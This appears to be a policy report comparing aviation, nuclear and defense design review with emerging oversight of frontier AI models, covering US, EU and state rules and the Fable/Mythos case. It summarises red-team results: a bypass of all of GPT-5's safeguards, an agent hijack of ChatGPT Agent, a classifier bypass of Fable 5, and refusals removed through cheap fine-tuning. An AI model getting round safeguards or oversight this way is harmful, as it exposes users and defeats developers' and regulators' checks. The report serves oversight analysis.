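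The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The company responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the filters that detect dangerous content. One attack on GPT-5 got past every layer of protection, but the testing did not delay the release. OpenAI was still working on a fix at launch, according to its safety report.

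CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff learn how the system worked, but they found the most serious problem only after launch. They combined two security flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and could take control of the computer the agent was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Most of these details come from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers asked for anything they didn't get.

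### The 30-day review in Washington

According to PPC Land, President Trump revoked an earlier federal reporting requirement on his first day back in office. But on June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review. The order gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency.

The review starts with a classified benchmark for hacking ability. If the NSA director finds that a model meets the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model." The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to strengthen their defenses before the public can use it. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence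 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order resembles the NRC's readiness assessment of a draft application, but the NSA's benchmark is narrower and covers only hacking. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon, or that deceived its developer, might never become a covered model.

The thoroughness of the review is hard to judge. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That reason applies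 less to basic rules, such as whether testers get a version without safeguards.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments, because they do not depend on developers' money. Defense contracting similarly separates the inspectors from the service that ordered the weapon.

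CAISI also has a problem with independence. PBS News reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House wants American AI companies to grow quickly, so the arrangement creates some of the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had.

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, NOTUS reported. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, complained that companies could still release powerful models under it, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). In practice, it may be less clear that companies can release models without approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration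 already does.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies went a little further on September 29, when they signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. They are also to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

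The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The dated commitments do not include sending the auditors' findings to the government, so company boards may learn more under the accord without officials learning anything. The arrangement is a weaker form of the FAA's delegation to Boeing, because Boeing's unit answered to the agency.

### What the European Union receives

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gets the earliest notice of a new model. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

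A company that spread a training run of 500 septillion operations evenly over 100 days would pass the threshold on day 2 and have to notify the Commission by day 16 at the latest. Because it planned the run in advance, it would arguably owe the notice even sooner. But the company mainly uses the notice to show that the model meets the threshold, or to explain why it should not count as risky. The notice cannot include test results for a model that has barely been trained. The nearest equivalent in aviation is the application for a type certificate, but the FAA then follows the design for years, while the Commission may see nothing detailed until the launch.

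A company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice must send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework within about five weeks of the notification, and a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, how the company trained it and how people use it, and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes the company's evaluations and any reports from outside evaluators. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first.

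A Model Report is similar to a reactor's safety analysis report, but the NRC questions the reactor company at length about its report before approving anything. The AI Office may get a Model Report on launch day, and the company does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself if the company's information is inadequate or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it can ask for access to the model or its source code. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. However, the AI Act mostly regulates models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only internally.

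### State laws and internal use

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and, before or at the release of each new frontier model, a report on that model. State officials can read the report at the same time as the public. In it, the developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

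SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, which the public does not get, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary is due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. This is the only duty now in force in the United States that is aimed directly at the period before release, and it resembles the regular reports that a defense contractor sends between design reviews. But the Pentagon can list the documents it wants in the contract and have staff at the plant check them, while California gets only a summary and SB 53 does not let it test the model.

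Three months is also a long interval between summaries. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. A company that began using a model internally just after sending a summary could similarly release the model before the next summary was due.

Illinois added an independent audit for large developers, which advocates had wanted in the other two states. The comparison in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the audits are annual and do not review the models themselves. An auditor might therefore find that a company had skipped a promised test without learning what the test would have shown.

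Supporters of these laws see them as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi makes a similar case for SB 53 but says that California needs to get better at evaluating models and checking companies' claims. Otherwise, officials have to trust the summaries they receive. The laws may also face a legal challenge. KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy could override some state AI laws.

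The existing arrangements differ most in how early officials first learn about a model:

| Arrangement | What triggers it | When officials first see something | Can officials test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes | The company's invitation | Usually in the last weeks or months before release | Yes, with the access the company gives |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's finding on hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes, if the company takes part |
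| EU notification | 10^25 training operations | Around the start of the main training run | Not as part of the notification |
| EU Model Report | Putting the model on the market | At release, or slightly later for the full report | The Commission can order a separate evaluation |
| California's internal-use summaries | A risk assessment of internal use | Up to three months after internal use begins | No |
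| State release reports | Release of a new model | At or shortly before release | No |

### Massachusetts and more frequent checks

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire outside evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months. Anthropic supports it, but Google and OpenAI oppose it. OpenAI wrote to lawmakers in August that the state should copy Illinois. The provision is part of a larger economic development bill, and in early September its future depended on a conference committee of the two chambers.

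The frequency could still change. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* would require developers to update a risk report every 180 days and retain a third party once a year. The report would have to contain enough information for a reasonable person to reach a conclusion similar to the company's, which would make it harder to submit a summary that only asserts that a model is safe.

Evaluations on a fixed schedule are more like routine factory inspections than design reviews. A fixed schedule suits a factory that does the same work all year, but an AI developer could finish and release a model between two evaluations.

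### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three major proposals on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations to check the companies. An early draft from June would have had CAISI license these organizations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This resembles the FAA's delegation, except that the checkers would not be the developer's own employees and would have no federal standard comparable to the rules FAA designees use to check an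 aircraft.

AI safety groups favored the audits in the June draft. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk. The bill has also lost some political support. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the original version, has not formally joined the new one. The new regulator's evaluation rules would largely determine how early officials learned about a model.

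Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as the FAA must certify an airliner before Boeing can deliver it. Verification organizations would do the testing. Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, and he called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Requiring approval would give officials far more influence than they have now, but if it covered only release, a company's employees could still use an unapproved model for months.

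The SAFE AI Act, which Beyer is drafting with Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would address that gap. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The NRC similarly has resident inspectors and the power to withhold a licence. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would give officials a reason to examine a model well before anyone used it.

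In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that companies write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, emphasizes clear rules and "an outside set of eyes."

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could stop a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify one.

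### Anthropic's changing proposals

Anthropic has proposed several versions of the rules it would have to follow. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator per developer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient one.

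A draft bill that leaked in October was weaker. It would let evaluators certify themselves and require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim argued that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety, although he praised the draft's security provisions. Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrode state laws.

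Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2." He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The evaluators would be similar to resident inspectors, and the waiting period would work like a design review in defense acquisition. The wait would come at a useful time, when the company had a finished model to test but did not yet rely on it for research. Officials would probably need to see a model even earlier to use the power to block training, because they could not judge a training run without knowing the company's plans and early results.

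Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture." Anthropic could gain if the rules were harder for smaller competitors to follow, but the rules would also slow its most advanced work. The October draft is a better reason for suspicion, because it shows how much the details can protect the company.

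## What counts as the design under review for a frontier AI model

Government evaluators inside an AI company would need to know which version of a model they were evaluating and which later changes would make their findings out of date. Neither is obvious, since Anthropic, for example, sells one set of weights under two names with different safeguards, and it can change the safeguards without changing the weights. Officials who oversee aircraft, reactors and weapons have faced the same problem for decades, and their rules are much more precise.

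### How the older regimes define a design

Under 14 CFR 21.31, an aircraft's type design is a collection of documents that mainly give the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft, and the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes that determine its strength. It also includes mandatory maintenance limits, such as how long a part may stay in service, and any other data an inspector would need to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. The type certificate adds operating limits, such as a maximum speed, so the FAA approves a design together with conditions on its use.

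After certification, the amount of review depends on the change. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness. The manufacturer can approve it using a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency any data. All other changes are major and need the FAA's approval. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat nearly the whole investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. Manufacturers prefer to avoid a new application, and Boeing avoided one for the 737 MAX.

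Companies also modify aircraft they did not design. A company that wants to turn another manufacturer's airliner into a freighter needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the modification and its effects on the rest of the aircraft.

The NRC ranks the design information by importance. In the original certification rule for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, Tier 1 contained the main design descriptions and the ITAAC, the checks on the finished plant. Tier 2 contained the supporting detail. A power company building the reactor could depart from Tier 2 without NRC permission if the change did not affect Tier 1 or the plant's operating limits and met a list of criteria. For example, the change could not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident, or make possible a type of accident that the NRC had not considered. The company always needed permission to change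 the Tier 2 details that the rule marked with an asterisk. Departing from Tier 1 required an exemption, and changing Tier 1 for all future plants required amending the regulation.

A weapon has several baselines because officials record its design in more detail as it matures. The functional baseline describes what the whole system must do. The allocated baseline divides those requirements among the major parts and is usually ready by the time of the preliminary design review. The product baseline contains the detailed design. The contractor prepares a first version of the product baseline for the critical design review, and inspectors later compare the baseline with a production unit.

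Military contracts have traditionally divided changes into two classes. A Class I change affects factors such as the weapon's performance, safety, cost or fit with other equipment, and the government must approve it. A Class II change might correct an error on a drawing, and an official usually just confirms that the contractor has classified it properly. Which changes need approval also depends on which baseline the government controls. If it controls only the functional baseline, the contractor can redesign a radar's circuit boards without asking, as long as the radar still has the required range.

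Engineers in all these industries decide how much review a change needs by estimating its effect. They can usually do this from the documents, because a drawing both identifies a part and lets an engineer calculate its strength. A model's weights identify it exactly, but nobody can work out what the model will do by reading them. A little extra training may change very little, or it may remove the model's refusals. A reviewer therefore has to look at more than the weights.

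### What officials could examine

| Object of review | When it exists | What officials could learn | How easily it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | Before the main training run | The planned scale, methods, security and expected abilities | The company may adjust it during the run |
| Training data | Partly before the run, partly during it | Whether it contains dangerous material or the answers to tests | The company can add or remove data at any stage |
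| Weights at a checkpoint | From early in training | What an intermediate version can do | The saved copy stays the same, but training soon overtakes it |
| Weights after further training | Before internal use and release | What the finished model can do and tends to do | A short, cheap training run can alter them |
| Model with its safeguards | Usually shortly before release | How hard it is for a given user to misuse the model | Sometimes within hours, with no change to the weights |
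| Product with tools and instructions | From the first internal use, then in another form at release | What the model can do in practice | Almost daily, and customers can add tools of their own |
| Developer's safety process | Before the model exists | Whether the company would notice a problem and act on it | Usually slowly, though the company can rewrite its rules |

A review of the training plan gives officials the most time, but they can only examine a forecast. Even the planned amount of computing power can be hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, and whether part of a run should count twice if the run fails and the company restarts it from an earlier version.

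The training data is too large for anyone to read, so officials would have to search or sample it. They could look, for example, for material on making pathogens or for leaked test answers that would inflate the model's score. Reviewing all the data in advance would be impossible, because the model generates much of the data for later training by attempting tasks.

A checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the model, is the first thing officials could test. But a checkpoint from pretraining follows instructions poorly and can look less capable than it is. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, therefore recommends giving it some extra training before testing.

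The weights after further training are the best ones to test for dangerous abilities, especially if officials can also test a helpful-only version. Employees will use the further-trained model, and a thief would want to steal it. The results are less useful for judging what a member of the public could do with the product, because safeguards might block the dangerous requests.

Tools can make a model more capable without any further training. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the risk also depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a long task. Capability can also depend on how long a model reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did better on many tasks when it had more computing power to reason before answering. An evaluation that allowed the model ten minutes per task might miss something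 it could do in ten hours.

Employees often have tools and access to systems that customers lack, so officials who tested only the public product could miss the riskier version.

Reviewing a developer's safety process resembles the FAA's approval of a factory's quality system. Officials might read a document like Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers particular models as well as the company's monitoring of internal use, its review process before internal deployment and its treatment of unreleased models. A good process makes it more likely that someone will catch a dangerous model, but it does not show whether the newest model is dangerous.

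### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one design or two?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

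Anthropic has sold its most powerful models this way since it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are small AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions on average. A customer of Fable 5 was therefore using two large models, with classifiers determining which one answered.

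Fable and Mythos are one design for a reviewer assessing what a thief or a rogue employee could do with the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 calls them "two configurations" of one model, and Anthropic ran its main risk evaluations on Mythos. Mythos is the right choice for measuring dangerous abilities, because Fable's extra safeguards will not give the model abilities that Mythos lacks.

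An official who tests only the version of a model with safeguards can underestimate what the model can do. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

Testing Mythos might not be enough either. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos 5.2 does not have Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. But the system card for version 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards," which suggests that some remained in that version. Evaluators would need a list of the safeguards that were on during each test.

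Fable and Mythos share weights, but they are two designs when the question is how the public could misuse the product. Fable's review has to include its classifiers and the weaker model behind them. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests on version 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker model. Officials who examined only the shared weights would have missed those attacks.

A single FAA type certificate can cover several models of an aircraft, and its data sheet records how they differ. Officials could likewise treat Fable and Mythos as one type with two approved configurations. They would test the weights once, then test whether each configuration's safeguards are suited to the people who will have access to it.

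### What the government did in June

On June 12, three days after the launch of version 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the bypass had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos, and that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

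Officials separated the two products when they restored access. They first let some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. On June 30 they lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI had tested the new safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

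The weights of Fable 5 did not change between the government restricting the product and allowing it back, according to paddo, so a system that tracked only the weights would have recorded no difference between the two versions. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the fault was in Fable's safeguards, and reviewing those alone would probably have been enough. But the government had reason to be cautious at first, because a user who gets past the safeguards has something much closer to Mythos.

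The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the government restricted use inside the company as well as sales, though only after the launch.

### Which changes should reopen a review

Officials could not repeat every test after every change, and most changes would not justify it. They could borrow the older regimes' method and decide in advance which part of a review each kind of change affects:

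| Change | Do the weights change? | What officials should review again |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the model to another data center | No | Security at the new site |
| Adjusting a classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests | No | That classifier, starting with attacks it used to stop |
| Allowing a type of request that the product used to block | No | What the public could now do with the model |
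| Giving the model new tools or access to internal systems | No | What the model can do with them |
| Further training | Yes | Dangerous abilities, behavior and safeguards |
| A new pretraining run | Yes | Everything |

Fable 5.1 is an example of a change that should reopen part of a review. When Anthropic released the model in September, the company began allowing all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model was also better at hacking than Fable 5. Anthropic may have been right that the defensive benefits were worth the risk, but an evaluation of Fable 5 could not have established that.

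Further training is harder to classify because its effects are hard to predict. An FAA engineer can be fairly sure that a new seat fabric will not alter how an airliner flies. An AI developer can be much less sure what further training will alter, so calling a training change minor before testing it would be a guess. The developer could run a short set of tests after each round of training and involve officials only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. This would resemble how the FAA handles minor changes, except that the company would classify the change after testing it.

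A company should always compare a new version of its model with the last version that officials reviewed. Suppose a model succeeds in 12 percent of hacking attempts when officials review it, and the company must report any increase of more than 5 percentage points. The company then updates the model ten times, and each update adds 2 points. If it compares each version only with the one before, it never has to report anything, although the model now succeeds in 32 percent of attempts. If it compares each version with the reviewed one, it has to report the third update, which brings the success rate to 18 percent.

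Developers already assess new versions partly by their differences from old ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the update on alignment risk as a "delta." Alignment risk is the danger from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Assessing differences is efficient, and aircraft certification relies on it heavily. But the 737 MAX shows the danger of long chains of revisions, since scattered documents inherited from its predecessor helped hide MCAS from FAA engineers.

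Safeguards may need the closest record-keeping because they change often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes a changelog dated June 11, two days after launch, which notes that the previous edition described the initial version of one set of safeguards. An official relying on a launch-day copy could already have had an outdated description.

### When a modified model counts as new in the EU

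The European Commission has a numerical rule for a narrower version of this question. Under its July 2025 guidelines, everything a developer does after starting a large pretraining run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training by that developer does not create a new model, however much it changes the results. If Anthropic built versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 from one pretraining run, all six Fable and Mythos products could be one model under the guidelines. The version numbers alone do not show whether it did.

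A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10^26. A company could therefore modify the model with 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, without becoming the provider of a new model.

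This is easy to apply and spares small companies that make modest adjustments. But the Commission measures how much computing power went into a change, whereas the FAA and the NRC consider its effect on safety. Stripping out a model's refusals takes very little computing power, and adding tools takes none. The limit also rises with the size of the original model, so an outsider can train the most capable models furthest before the rule applies. The Commission called the one-third figure an indicative criterion, which leaves room to change it.

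The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to the older regimes. Signatories must update their Model Report when a change materially undermines their stated reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. The company still decides which changes are material, as under the FAA's disclosure rules for aircraft.

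California's SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but it does not define the phrase. A company could reasonably argue that a new classifier does not modify the model at all.

### The case that the product is too hard to define

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that officials could run an approval system for AI without first solving this problem. They compare frontier AI with drugs, where the regulator mainly governs a molecule. The molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so the Food and Drug Administration can combine data from thousands of patients. For AI, a report of harm from one version may be weak evidence about another with different training, tools or safeguards. Regulators could also know everything about the original model yet never see a modified copy.

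This objection is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because thousands of people may modify them. It is weaker for a model like Mythos, because the developer holds the weights, can record each version it uses, and can easily tell the versions apart with a digital fingerprint. It is still hard, even for the developer's own safety staff, to decide whether a test of one version applies to another.

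Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval is impossible. They expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to help. They think AI so far lacks the conditions that make drug approval work, some of which developed over decades alongside the regulator.

Carpenter and Ezell also recognize that defining the product as whatever goes on sale would leave out models that companies use only internally. A thief could steal and use a model that its developer never released, whereas there is little risk of this with a failed drug sitting on a shelf. They therefore ask whether the government should require approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for running the data centers where companies train and store these models.

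Any of those requirements would bring officials in before employees started using a model, if officials could detect the activity. Carpenter and Ezell think the companies that supply the computing power may be able to see large training runs. It would be much harder to tell from outside when staff first use a finished model, because the same computers may already be running other models for customers.

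### Certifying the training run

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and adapts the FAA's type certification to AI, with an approval at the end of each phase of development. A company would enter the process if it planned to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A new regulator, the Federal AI Administration, would have to authorize the training run before it began.

To get this authorization, the company would submit:

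- a full description of the model's structure, training data and intended uses
- a timetable showing how much computing power each stage of training will use
- forecasts of the model's performance at checkpoints, with a range for each
- its safety measures during training
- its security at every site where it will train or store the model

The forecasts are the most useful part of this proposal, because they give officials something to compare a model with while it is still changing. If a checkpoint fell outside its forecast range, the company would have to revise its later forecasts and might have to strengthen security. In extreme cases, the regulator could pause training, for example if a model matched the best in the world only a third of the way through its run and was still expected to improve substantially.

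A company would have some reason to forecast honestly, because a forecast that was too high would make it pay for protections it did not need, and one that was too low could lead to a pause. But the company could ask for very wide ranges. *Certified Safe* accepts that these may be necessary for an unusual model, which is also the kind officials would most want to watch.

The proposal describes its object as "precisely the model itself," excluding products that other people build with it. In practice, the certificate would also state where the company may deploy the model and which safety measures must stay in place, much as a type certificate includes operating limits. Fable and Mythos would fit this scheme fairly well as two sets of conditions for the same weights.

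The entry threshold is less convincing because a capable model can fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that in 2024 o1-mini, a small relative of o1, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator make exceptions for new methods and unusual designs, but officials would first have to hear about such a model.

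In principle, *Certified Safe* handles internal deployment better than any scheme based on release, because officials would know about the model before training and internal use would have its own certification category. A model for a few trusted employees might face fewer requirements on bias, for example, than one for the public. Employees could not legally use a new model until it was certified for internal use.

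This would be hard to enforce, and *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use among the main challenges. An airline could hardly carry passengers on an uncertified airliner without anyone noticing, but an AI company's staff could use an uncertified model in the data center where it was trained, and perhaps describe the work as testing. The regulator would need to define where testing ends. A workable rule is that it ends when employees start relying on the model's output or connect the model to systems the company actually uses. Inspectors could then check the company's logs for such use.

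### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid much of the problem by regulating the company. Their rules would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research, for instance $1 billion a year. They do not reject all requirements for particular models, but they mainly argue that a model's characteristics are a poor basis for deciding when the law applies.

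It is hard to define a new model when companies fine-tune, combine and build on old ones. A strict definition would require paperwork for every small adjustment, while a loose one could miss an important change. One proposal would instead have each developer report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using. The developer would also report any big decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

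Ball and Ramakrishnan's main comparison is with banking. After a drug leaves the factory, the company's actions do not usually make it more dangerous. A bank's failure in one process can suddenly make its products risky, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since developers keep running and changing the models people use.

Regulating the company would also cover dangers that no single model contains. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker one that does. Each might look acceptable in its own review, but an employee who could use both together would have something more dangerous than either alone. Rules about models would also not cover a company's failure to protect a valuable training method or to screen new employees.

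Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may eventually spread to companies below any spending threshold. They also expect courts and regulators to recognize when a company tries to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among several legal entities, because so few companies are at the frontier.

Of the three approaches, this one deals with internal deployment most directly. Officials would not have to wait for a release or decide whether an unfinished model was a product yet, because the developer's duties would already apply to everything it was training or storing. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a company using a powerful model internally to make money in financial markets. The regular reports could come too late, as California's summaries can, so the duty to report big decisions would be essential. Starting to use a much stronger model internally should count as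 one.

Still, someone at the company would have to judge which gains were "substantial." Boeing's staff made a similar judgment about MCAS and got it wrong. A regulator could reduce this risk by naming some decisions that always count, such as starting a large training run or giving a new model access to the company's own code.

Regulating the company determines who has to report, but models still have to be tracked, because an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability has to say which weights, safeguards and tools produced it. The developer's duties could depend on its size, while each test result could include a fingerprint of the weights and a record of the other settings.

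## What a reviewer measures against, and how long it takes

Officials who know which version of a model they are testing still need a standard to compare the results with. Reviewers of aircraft, reactors and weapons have numerical targets, which companies know before they start designing. Testing alone can't show that a design meets the strictest targets, so engineers combine tests with calculations and with records of how similar parts have performed. AI reviewers have plenty of tests, but few agreed targets and little evidence from calculations or past performance.

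### One in a billion

The best-known target comes from aviation. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each kind of catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill at least two people and usually destroy the airplane. Because the limit applies to each kind of failure separately, it is not a target for the accident rate.

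British regulators derived the number for Concorde in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents. They therefore set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system faults together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each. These were rough guesses, but the FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed to meet it have been acceptably safe in service.

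The FAA combines the number with a simpler rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Engineers must normally assume that any one part will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the airplane would survive.

Engineers estimate the probability of several failures together by drawing a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to a particular disaster. In one of the FAA's examples, disaster follows if two parts both fail. One part fails once in 10 million hours, so the chance of its failing on a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 in 10 million. The other fails four times in a million hours, but nobody would notice until the next check, and checks are 1,000 hours apart. The chance that it has already failed can therefore reach 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances gives a probability of disaster of one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per flight hour.

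This meets the target, but the design still fails because the FAA limits the chance of such a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. Checking the part every 250 hours would solve the problem.

The failure rates should come from the service history of the same or similar parts where possible. The FAA also publishes accepted probabilities for some outside events, such as strong crosswinds. If there is no accepted figure and the company can't justify one of its own, it has to assume the event will happen.

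### Targets for reactors and weapons

The NRC compares new reactor designs with two goals. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. For NuScale's first design, the NRC also wanted the containment to fail in fewer than one in ten core-damage accidents. A design that only just met the core-damage and containment goals could still miss the large-release goal.

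These numbers support a broader aim in the NRC's 1986 policy statement. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.

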